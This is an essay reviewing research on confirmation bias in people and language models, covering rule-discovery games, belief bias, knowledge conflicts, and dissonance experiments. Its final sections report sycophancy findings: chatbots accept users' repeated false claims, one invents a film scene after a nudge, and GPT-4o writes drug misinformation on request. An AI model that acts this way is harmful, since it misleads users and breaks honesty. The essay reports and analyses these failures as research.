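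People who are looking for a rule don't know which of these situations they are in, but they can estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess. Let z₊ be the probability that a case which fits the guess breaks the rule, and z₋ the probability that a case which doesn't fit the guess obeys the rule. If the guess and the rule each cover the same share p of all cases, then

z₊ = z₋ × (1 − p) / p

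Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever p is below one half. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 50 people, 30 of them correctly. She has a 20 in 50 chance of finding the hypothesis wrong if she examines someone it picks out, but only a 20 in 950 chance if she examines someone else. Klayman and Ha argued that most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern minorities, as this one does.

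"Seeking disconfirmation" can thus mean testing cases that the guess says will fail, or testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. Only the second is a plausible norm. In Wason's task, both meanings pick out the same cases, so the students' positive tests were a mistake, but the same habit would have helped the doctor.

In another version of the task, Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) kept Wason's rule but called increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED", so students had two rules to find. Klayman and Ha report that these students made even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful, because they made positive tests of both rules.

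### The same game with language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They tested eight different models, none newer than 2025, but report eleven because they count three Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking mode and once without.

Each game began with a triple that satisfied four rules. For example, −77, 75, −47 consists of odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and contains a multiple of 3. Each of the four was the hidden rule in a separate game, so 20 starting triples gave 80 games. In every turn, the model announced a rule, then proposed a triple and learned whether it fit the hidden rule. The model received no feedback on the rules it announced, and the game lasted 45 turns even if it had already found the right one.

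Two other language models did the scoring. One judged whether an announcement meant the same as the hidden rule. The other translated each announcement into a short computer program, which the experimenters ran on the model's next triple to see whether it fitted. A human check of 200 decisions of each kind agreed with 198 and 197 of them. The experimenters then calculated

ratio = triples that break the current announcement / triples that fit it

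and stopped counting in each game at the first correct announcement.

They also tried two interventions that psychologists developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. Dual-Goal asks the model to find both the DAX rule and the MED rule. The table shows the ratio without an intervention, followed by the percentage of games in which the model found the rule.

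| Model | Thinking mode | Ratio | Right at first guess | Right within 45 turns | With Think-in-Opposites | With Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.25 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.37 | 5 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.35 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.15 | 9 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.72 | 18 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.19 | 13 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
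| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.50 | 23 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 0.14 | 15 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 0.32 | 8 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 0.36 | 11 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 0.66 | 9 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model mostly tested triples that fitted the rule it had announced. At the lowest ratio, about one test in eight didn't fit the announced rule, and at the highest about two in five didn't. GPT-4o was right in nine games, each time before it had proposed any triples, so it never found a rule by testing.

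Jhaveri and colleagues report that the interventions raised the success rate from 42 to 56 per cent on average. Those figures match the averages for the six runs in thinking mode, but over all eleven runs the averages are about 32 and 39 per cent. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 per cent, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13 per cent.

The ratio rose in 18 of the 22 comparisons, but partly because the Think-in-Opposites prompt explicitly instructed models to propose triples that contradict their current idea. Under Dual-Goal, a triple that breaks the DAX rule may be a positive test of the MED rule, as it was for Tweney's students. Success also did not always depend on the ratio. QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent with Think-in-Opposites, although its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

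### Training the habit into a model

A prompt instruction has to be included every time, so the experimenters tested whether models could learn the habit permanently. They finetuned Qwen3 models on test turns produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, but left the prompt out of the training examples. The training games had different rules from the evaluation games.

After training on its own outputs, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 64 per cent of games, up from 41, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 21 to 35 per cent, which narrowly missed significance. Its success rate reached 59 per cent when it was trained on the larger model's outputs instead, but training on outputs the larger model had produced without the intervention was enough to raise it to 44 per cent. More than half of the improvement from 21 to 59 could therefore have come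 from imitating a model that was better at the game.

The experimenters then gave the finetuned models the Blicket test, a task adapted from research on children, in which certain objects switch on a machine. The player must find out which objects matter and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. Finetuning on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57 to 77 per cent. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 32 to 34 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

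In a further test, the models attempted hard mathematics problems and had up to five more tries after a wrong answer. This time the smaller model benefited more from finetuning. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33 per cent before finetuning, but the larger model's improvement from 73 to 80 per cent was not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from sticking less to the first answer. That may be right, but they did not give the mathematics problems to a model finetuned on ordinary outputs, so practice at long games with feedback could also explain it.

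### Broad rules, narrow rules and thinking mode

*Failing to Falsify* acknowledges Klayman and Ha's objection and replies that its hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's. But only three of the 16 test rules fit clearly more than half of all triples in the range the experimenters used, −99 to 100. One requires at least one odd number, another at least one multiple of 3, and the third a mixture of signs. The rules that require all primes, all cubes, or all numbers ending in 1 each fit fewer than one triple in 500.

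The objection depends on whether the hidden rule covers every triple that fits the model's guess, and others besides. Suppose the starting triple is −1, −21, −81, the hidden rule is "all negative", and the model guesses "descending". Neither includes the other. The triple 9, 5, 2 fits the guess but gets a "no", so this positive test refutes the guess. The triple −5, −30, −70 also fits the guess but gets a "yes", which provides little information. The ratio counts both tests as confirmatory. The experimenters could have measured how often a triple that fit the guess got a "no", which would have shown how often the models' positive tests were useful.

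This may explain the study's most awkward result, which is that thinking mode made all three Qwen3 models more successful even though they proposed a smaller share of triples that broke the rules they had announced. The ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15 for the 8B model, from 0.72 to 0.19 for the 14B and from 0.50 to 0.14 for the 32B. It fell both in games they solved and in games they didn't. The extra successes didn't come from better first guesses either. Excluding games in which the first guess was right, the three models found the rule in 5, 5 and 10 per cent of games without thinking mode, and in 13, 21 and 26 per cent with it.

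Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not come from reduced confirmation bias. This must be right if confirmation bias means a low ratio, but the models may still have become better at refuting their guesses. With over 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, instead of about eight tokens in all, a model could work out that 9, 5, 2 would distinguish "descending" from "all negative" and that −5, −30, −70 would not. It could also draw better conclusions from the same answers.

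The high ratios without thinking mode may also be misleading, because a model can break its own rule by accident. In one example from the human check, a model's proposed rule was that all the numbers were prime, and it then tested 2, 4, 35. This could have been a deliberate attempt to disprove the rule or a mistake about whether 4 and 35 are prime. The scoring program counts the test as disconfirming either way, and a model that writes only a few tokens seems more likely to make such mistakes.

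Across models and prompts, higher ratios went with higher success. This is weak evidence that disconfirming tests cause success, since a more capable model might be better at both. A smaller experiment in the same study raised the ratio directly. Each model received a list of 12 possible rules, was told that all were equally likely, and had only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model found the rule in 79 per cent of games either way. The ratio also roughly doubled for the other two models, and their success rates rose by 9 and 2 percentage points.

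### Models and students

The models' ratios look like those of the students who first announced a wrong rule. But to calculate the ratios, Wason compared each reason with all the triples that followed, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues compared each announcement only with the next triple.

The two methods can give very different ratios for the same behaviour. One of Wason's students tried 8-10-12 because two is added each time, then 14-16-18 and 20-22-24 as even numbers in order, then 1-3-5 because two is added again. Wason's method makes ten pairs from her four reasons and the triples, eight compatible and two incompatible, so her ratio of incompatible to compatible is 0.25. If we treat each reason as her current guess and compare it only with the next triple, two triples fit and one doesn't, so the ratio is 0.5.

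The studies also averaged differently. Wason calculated a ratio for each student and took the mean, so each student counted equally. The study of models pooled all the tests. A game that the model never solved contributed 45 tests, while a solved game usually contributed about ten or fewer, so the overall ratio mostly describes what a model does when it is stuck.

The success rates are also hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73 per cent of games, and 21 of the 29 students, or 72 per cent, eventually found theirs. But the students had a single rule to find and were told when an announcement was wrong. The model got no feedback on its announcements, but it could make 45 and needed only one to be right, without having to identify which. A student who announced a rule was claiming to be sure of it, so a wrong first announcement is better evidence of overconfidence than anything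 in the models' game.

### A game in which positive tests fail

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed the games in *FALSIFYBENCH* with Klayman and Ha's objection in mind. They used categories of words instead of numbers, partly because the 2-4-6 problem is very likely in models' training data. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". The obvious guesses are too narrow, so a player can refute them only by testing examples that fall outside them. Players had 20 turns and stated their current hypothesis with every test.

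Twelve models played 100 games each. The share of positive tests was between 66 and 82 per cent for the models without built-in reasoning, but 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat, which tested outside its own hypothesis almost three times as often as inside it. GPT-5.2-Chat was also the most successful, finding 75 per cent of the rules. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41 per cent, and the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano found only 12 per cent. Overall, models that made more positive tests tended to find fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78).

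In this game, positive tests were mistakes most of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues had another model classify how each hypothesis related to the hidden rule on each turn. For almost all the players, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half the turns. Tests refuted the current hypothesis in 59 per cent of turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 18 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Models that made fewer positive tests had more refutations (correlation −0.94).

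The reasoning models' low shares of positive tests seem to conflict with the Qwen3 results, where thinking mode lowered the ratio. However, *FALSIFYBENCH* compared different models rather than one model in two modes, so differences in training could be responsible. The tasks also differ, and it may be easier to see that a guess of "mammals" leaves out birds than to see what "descending" leaves out.

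The choice of which rules to test also contributed to failure. In 92 per cent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the words begin with the same letter. A player who tests such a guess properly will reject it, but may use up several turns doing so.

### Illustrating a rule instead of testing it

A model could produce mostly positive tests without favouring any view. In the number game, it writes a rule and then a triple right after it. Textbooks often give an example right after a rule, so a model that had learned this pattern would write "all three numbers are even" and then 2-4-6 to illustrate it, whether or not it had anything like confidence in the rule.

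This would still be a positive test strategy on the behavioural reading, and it would still lead to errors in Wason's environment. But it would be poor evidence for the functional reading, which requires something like a prior view. Jhaveri and colleagues checked how settled the announcements were by having Qwen3-8B regenerate 100 of them, ten times each, from the same point in the game. The new announcements matched the original 82 per cent of the time on average, so the originals were not arbitrary, but the model named a different rule nearly a fifth of the time.

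An experimenter could test the explanation by replacing the rule the model announced with another that fits the evidence equally well. If the model's next triples fit the inserted rule as often as they would have fitted its own, the model is probably illustrating whatever rule was stated last. The experimenter could also let the model propose triples without announcing a rule, then compare them with the rule it names at the end. Neither study included these tests.

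Illustration alone does not easily explain the results of the games with a list of 12 possible rules. The models still announced a rule before each triple, but the Qwen3 ratios in thinking mode were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main experiment. Part of the difference may be due to the shorter games, since long unsuccessful games had a lot of weight in the main experiment. GPT-5.2-Chat is a clearer counterexample, because it stated a hypothesis with every test and usually chose examples that did not fit that hypothesis.

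The effect of the list resembles a finding about people. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (*Memory & Cognition*, 1989) reports that students consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses, as in the 2-4-6 task. People and models may both search more widely when they don't have to invent the alternatives themselves. If so, a low ratio in the number game partly reflects difficulty in thinking of other rules rather than reluctance to give up a favourite.

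### Agents that look for their own evidence

Games with hidden rules are artificial, and some researchers have instead studied agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosed faults in a simulated appliance. A language model classified about half of their actions as ones that could help confirm the current diagnosis. The agents had little reason to prefer these, because they learned separately from the simulation whether their diagnosis was correct. They chose more actions that could count against the diagnosis when initial uncertainty was high, which is sensible if several faults are still possible.

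A rate of about half is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available actions were confirmatory. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) provides such a baseline. Its agents also had to find the true cause of a fault, and 24.1 per cent of the 6,596 experiments they chose could distinguish that cause from an alternative, compared with 19.2 per cent for random choices. An agent that avoided unwelcome evidence should score below chance. These agents scored above it, although the study compares their weak preference for such experiments to confirmation bias.

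Those agents had more trouble using evidence than finding it. Better searching would not have helped much, because in 91 per cent of sessions they found evidence that could distinguish between the competing causes before they settled on a diagnosis. Only 30 per cent of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct.

Newer models differ greatly from one another. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much more often agents adopted a wrong answer when a hypothesis was planted before they searched. The increase was 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the rate fell by one or two points. The agents did not form the planted hypothesis themselves, so the GPT-5.6 results could reflect sycophancy as well as confirmation bias.

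The study also measured how often the relevant evidence turned up in the search. With the planted hypothesis, this rate fell by 55.5 and 41 points for the two GPT-5.6 models, which suggests that the hypothesis affected what they looked for. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, wrong answers increased by 15.2 points even though the evidence turned up just as often as without the hypothesis. Its errors presumably arose after the search, in interpreting the evidence.

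## Belief-consistent responding in judging evidence

It was unclear whose view the GPT-5.6 agents favoured, and the same doubt arises when a model judges evidence that someone gives it. Suppose a user shows a model a report claiming that coffee stunts children's growth, and the model calls the report unconvincing. Most of its training text on the subject contradicts that claim, the model itself contradicted it two turns earlier, and the user has just remarked that the report looks like nonsense. The model's verdict is equally consistent with its training text, its earlier statement and the user's opinion.

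An experimenter can separate these influences by changing one at a time. Replacing coffee with an invented plant removes the influence of what the model learned about coffee. Deleting the model's earlier answer, or attributing it to someone else, removes the commitment to that answer. The experimenter can also leave out or reverse the user's remark to test the effect of pressure to agree.

If only the last change makes a difference, the model was deferring to the user. Confirmation bias favours a view of one's own, and the only candidates for that are what the model absorbed in training and what it has already answered. (Whether either amounts to a belief is a further question.)

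### When a prior view should win

An answer that fits an earlier view isn't necessarily biased, because a good reasoner also lets prior knowledge count. Suppose a model has good grounds to be 95 per cent sure that a medicine is safe, and then reads a web page that calls it dangerous. Half of such pages are careful and get these things right 90 per cent of the time. The other half are right only by chance. Then

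P(page says "dangerous" | safe) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

P(page says "dangerous" | dangerous) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The odds that the medicine is safe fall from 19:1 to about 8.1:1 (19 × 0.3/0.7). The model should still be 89 per cent sure that the medicine is safe, so it is correct to reject the page's conclusion.

The model should also give the page less credence. Careful pages seldom call safe medicines dangerous, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this page is careful drops from 50 to 22 per cent. Trusting a source less because it contradicts a well-supported belief is therefore not in itself a bias.

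Using a prior opinion to judge evidence becomes a bias if the judge counts that opinion twice. He might first mark the page down to 22 per cent because it disagrees with him, and then use that mark to decide how much the page proves. He would end up 93 per cent sure that the medicine is safe, and the bias would account for the four points above the 89 per cent he would reach by counting his opinion once.

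Except in invented examples, nobody knows how sure a model ought to be or how many web pages are carefully written. Experimenters can get around this by setting a task in which prior opinions should not affect the answer, or by telling the model exactly how reliable the evidence is.

### Belief bias

Logic provides tasks of the first sort. An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were, and what anyone thinks of the conclusion is irrelevant. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it isn't. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give examples in which logic and belief conflict:

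- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid, because whales would walk if all mammals did. The argument about roses is invalid even though its conclusion is true. By the same reasoning, cows would be flowers, because they need water too.

The best-known comparison of models with people on such problems is *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022). In a 1983 experiment that they cite, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90 per cent of the time if the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that these could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to people, Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all five models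 judged syllogisms more accurately when the conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither.

People tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, but logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM 2 models showed the same asymmetry, while Chinchilla and the remaining PaLM 2 model did not. Even among syllogisms of the same type, those that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too.

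Other tasks gave different results. When asked to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", both people and models were usually right, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. In the four-card selection task, people and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. This is not quite belief bias, because a realistic rule is more familiar but doesn't make a wrong choice of cards more believable.

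*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found content effects in multiple-choice syllogisms and in several other rules of inference. Together, these studies support the functional reading better than any single test does.

More recent models seem to show less belief bias. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and told them to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it did not. This instruction makes it hard to blame errors on models thinking they were being asked whether the conclusion was true. Twelve of the models were more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The difference was under 2 points in the best models, which made too few errors to show much bias, and as large as 46.9 points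 in the weaker ones.

The larger figures may not measure belief bias, however. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues counted those as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems in which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they "conflicted" were valid. A program that answered "incorrect" to everything would be right on about 78 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points while ignoring the content of the problems. The 80 syllogisms with real words are much better balanced, and a comparison restricted to them would have been more informative.

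SemEval-2026, a set of public competitions in language processing, had a task on this problem. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers scored each system by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where the content effect measures how far believability influences the answers. A system with 90 per cent accuracy scores 90 if it has no content effect, but only about 53 if its content effect is 1.

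One entry, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), translates each sentence into logical formulas and passes them to Prover9, a program that checks proofs by fixed rules. Prover9 cannot have a belief bias because it has no information about roses. But a language model writes the formulas, and its information about roses could still influence them.

### Documents that contradict what a model learned

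Most evidence isn't a syllogism, so prior beliefs should carry some weight in judging it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Jian Xie and colleagues first recorded what models answered from memory, then gave them documents that contradicted those answers. The models readily adopted a contradictory claim if the document was coherent and convincing. But when they received both supporting and contradictory documents, they tended to keep their original answers, which Xie and colleagues called a strong confirmation bias.

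Calling this result a bias may be unfair. If the documents on the two sides are equally strong, their likelihood ratios cancel, so a Bayesian who was 70 per cent sure before reading them should still be 70 per cent sure afterwards and give the same answer. The result would show a bias only if the contradictory evidence was clearly stronger, or if the model became more confident after reading both sides.

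*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, points more to the opposite error. Even when the models had answered correctly without a retrieved document, they adopted false information from one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the false claim was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires. It is harder to judge whether the models accepted the documents too often, since people also usually accept what they read in a reference work.

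In arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis likewise found that models gave their initial preferences too little weight. Someone who can check a correct product has no reason to doubt it because a calculator gives an answer that differs by ten. So what models learned in training influences how they judge arguments, but they often give it up too easily when a document or tool contradicts it.

### Keeping an answer once given

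Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoided the problem of unknown reliability by stating the adviser's reliability in the prompt. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, answered 2,000 questions about cities, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then gave it the response of a fictitious adviser, described as another language model that was right 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. Because the adviser was invented, the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

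The experimenters also controlled whether Gemma's first answer was visible to it. In half the conditions they left the answer in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". When they replaced it, Gemma had no trace of having answered, but the experimenters still knew its choice and confidence.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0 and 39.2 per cent of cases respectively. When Gemma could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed the answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high on average. When it saw neither its answer nor any advice, its average confidence was almost exactly right. Psychologists call this attachment to a past decision choice-supportive bias.

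Gemma's first answer gave it no information that it couldn't work out again, because the same network was answering the same question. Another model's answer would be better evidence, since that model might have information about cities that Gemma lacks. But when the experimenters said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, it no longer had the effect, and Gemma changed 33.2 per cent of the visible answers and 31.3 per cent of the hidden ones.

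Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma copied the answer without processing the question again. When the experimenters asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, it rejected 74.5 per cent of these substitutes, compared with 8.8 per cent of its real answers. The second was that Gemma relied more on its context than on its training. The effect persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, where Gemma changed 17.2 per cent of visible answers and 33.2 per cent of hidden ones.

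Even so, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. In the trials with hidden answers, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. Suppose Gemma was 80 per cent confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chose A. The odds on B should fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so Gemma should be 63 per cent confident in B and keep it. With a change 2.58 times as large, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent and it would switch to A. When the adviser agreed with Gemma, its confidence changed by close to the right amount, 1.095 times what Bayes' rule allows.

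By Bayes' rule, one should give up an answer only if one's confidence in it is lower than the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees. Gemma gave up its hidden answers much sooner:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which Bayes' rule says to switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer in which it had 70 per cent confidence when an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options.

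Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models did not show confirmation bias, at least under these conditions, because the models gave extra weight to contrary advice, not to supporting advice. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call the effect of a visible answer a confirmation bias. Both uses of the term are defensible. A visible answer kept the final answer closer to the earlier one than the evidence warranted, which is belief-consistent responding. But confirmation bias in weighing evidence requires giving extra weight to evidence that agrees, and Gemma did the opposite.

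The two errors can offset each other, which makes both harder to see. When Gemma's answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, Gemma gave the advice about twice its proper weight, even after correcting for the boost from seeing its answer. But its final confidence was only about 9 points too high. A test of this condition alone might have led to the conclusion that Gemma updated nearly as a Bayesian would and only slightly favoured its own answer.

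OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. The experimenters found that GPT-4o also overreacted to contrary advice, but they could not check this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. They also could not test whether a visible answer makes a model overrate advice that agrees with it, because Gemma's confidence when its answer was visible was already above 90 per cent in most cases.

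### Essays about Putin

Stronger claims about self-consistency come from work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In a standard experiment, people write an essay defending a position they reject, and afterwards many of them like the position better. The change is larger when they think they chose freely to write the essay, and sometimes occurs only then, because people who were ordered to write it can attribute their action to the order.

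Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, repeated this with GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four scales using its broad knowledge. Its ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after favourable essays than after the statistics essays, and 1.8 lower after hostile ones. Lehr and colleagues note that effects in people are much smaller.

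The researchers recognised that this could be a "context window effect". Text that praises somebody tends to continue with more praise, and a program that continues text will do the same, whether or not it has an attitude to defend. Their second study therefore varied whether GPT-4o was told it had a choice. In half of the 900 conversations, they instructed it to write one kind of essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

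| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice made both shifts about a third larger, measured from the statistics essays in the same column. Better essays don't seem to explain this, because the difference remained when Lehr and colleagues controlled for essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5. They take it as evidence of "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but leave open how closely the process resembles the one in people.

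However, about three quarters of the shift occurred without any choice. This is unusual in people, but a context window effect would explain it. Dissonance also requires the essay to conflict with the writer's attitude. Unless GPT-4o started out neutral about Putin, at most one kind of essay could have conflicted with its attitude, yet both kinds moved the ratings by similar amounts. Offering a choice also changed the wording of the prompt, which may have influenced the ratings for reasons unrelated to agency, just as small changes of wording influence many other answers.

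Cummins and colleagues made the last objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* and supported it with an experiment. Whether an essay was positive or negative about Putin affected GPT-4o's ratings independently of who had written it. If the ratings shift after GPT-4o reads a stranger's essay, the shift doesn't require the model to reconcile its opinion with its own behaviour.

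In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described mimicry of dissonance and never claimed that the model was sentient. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. Even if strangers' essays affect the model's responses, choice could have an additional effect. The decisive test would use identical essays, half labelled as GPT-4o's own and half as someone else's, with and without an offer of choice. If the offer still affected responses to essays labelled as someone else's, the effect of choice would not depend on the self.

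The latitude experiment made this kind of comparison, and the label did matter. The two results need not conflict. An essay gives a model a page of one-sided text to continue, whoever wrote it, but a single letter such as "b" has hardly any content, so its origin could matter more.

### Agreeing with the user

Some writers use "confirmation bias" in another sense. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025), an article with no experiments of its own, applies the term when a chatbot "confirms the user's premise rather than questioning it". For example, if a user asks why a theory is definitely true, the chatbot may explain why without questioning whether it is true.

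A chatbot that agrees with the user's stated view at the cost of accuracy may well strengthen the user's confirmation bias, but the chatbot itself is showing sycophancy. Sycophancy and confirmation bias lead to the same answer when the user and the model start out on the same side. When the user disputes something the model has said, a model with confirmation bias would hold on to its answer too firmly, while a sycophantic model would give it up too readily. A test therefore needs cases where the user disagrees with the model to tell the two tendencies apart.

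A test also has to establish what the model answers without the user's opinion. HAUNT does this in a separate conversation. The researchers explain in Stuff (2026) that a model first produces true and false statements about a film or book, then checks them in a new conversation, and finally faces a user who insists on one of the false ones. Models sometimes accept a statement they have already identified as false. In an example from RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a chatbot correctly denies that the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene mentioning Hitler, but after a nudge it may agree that there is one and invent it.

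*When Helpfulness Backfires* reports an even wider gap between the facts models can recall and what they write. The models could match the brand names of common drugs with their generic names almost perfectly. The experimenters then asked for misinformation that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the experimenters added to the prompt that it could refuse, it rejected 31 of them. The added sentence contained no pharmacology, so a lack of drug knowledge can't explain why GPT-4o had complied before.

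In November 2026, several outlets reported that chatbots give in to false claims if users repeat them often enough. The reports were based on a study in *Scientific Reports* by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. According to *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026), the researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. Across all 5,000 replies per model, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 per cent (four replies).

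These figures support a narrower claim than the headlines made. Six of the seven models resisted nearly all the repetitions, and all seven were well behind the current generation when the study appeared. The annotators also counted a reply as affirming the misinformation if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood. Agreement with the user may therefore have been rarer than the rates suggest.

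Repetition also strengthens two opposing influences. By the fiftieth turn, a model that has kept rejecting the claim has 49 of its own rejections in its context, along with 50 assertions by the user. A pull towards consistency would lead it to keep rejecting the claim, while sycophancy would lead it to agree. In some conversations GPT-3.5 alternated between agreeing and disagreeing, which is poor evidence that it was protecting either its own view or the user's.

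In a second experiment, the user argued more and more forcefully over 33 prompts and ended with insults. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that most models held up fairly well, but that the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1 per cent under repetition to 22.2 per cent. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a press release, attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that nobody could interpret reliably. The 22.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the model changed its position.

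The third experiment is a control for the others. The researchers took replies in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and showed them to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one, so their errors came from the conversation and not from what they had learned. GPT-3.5 corrected only 32 per cent, and some of its errors may have come from gaps in its knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four such replies, which is too few to draw much from.

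Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a similar test in a report presented by UNESCO and University College London. All 15 models eventually adopted false statements about the climate under repeated pressure. Without the rates, this is weak evidence of how easily they did so, since a model that gave in once in a thousand challenges would count the same as one that always did.

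Giving way is sometimes correct, since a user who objects may be right. A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on every test in which the user is mistaken. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes DuET-PD, a test that tracks how a model's position changes over several turns of persuasion. The test's developers also propose a training method that balances examples of good persuasion, which the model should accept, with examples of misleading persuasion, which it should resist. Measuring sycophancy requires both kinds of example, because a model should change its position as far as the user's evidence warrants.

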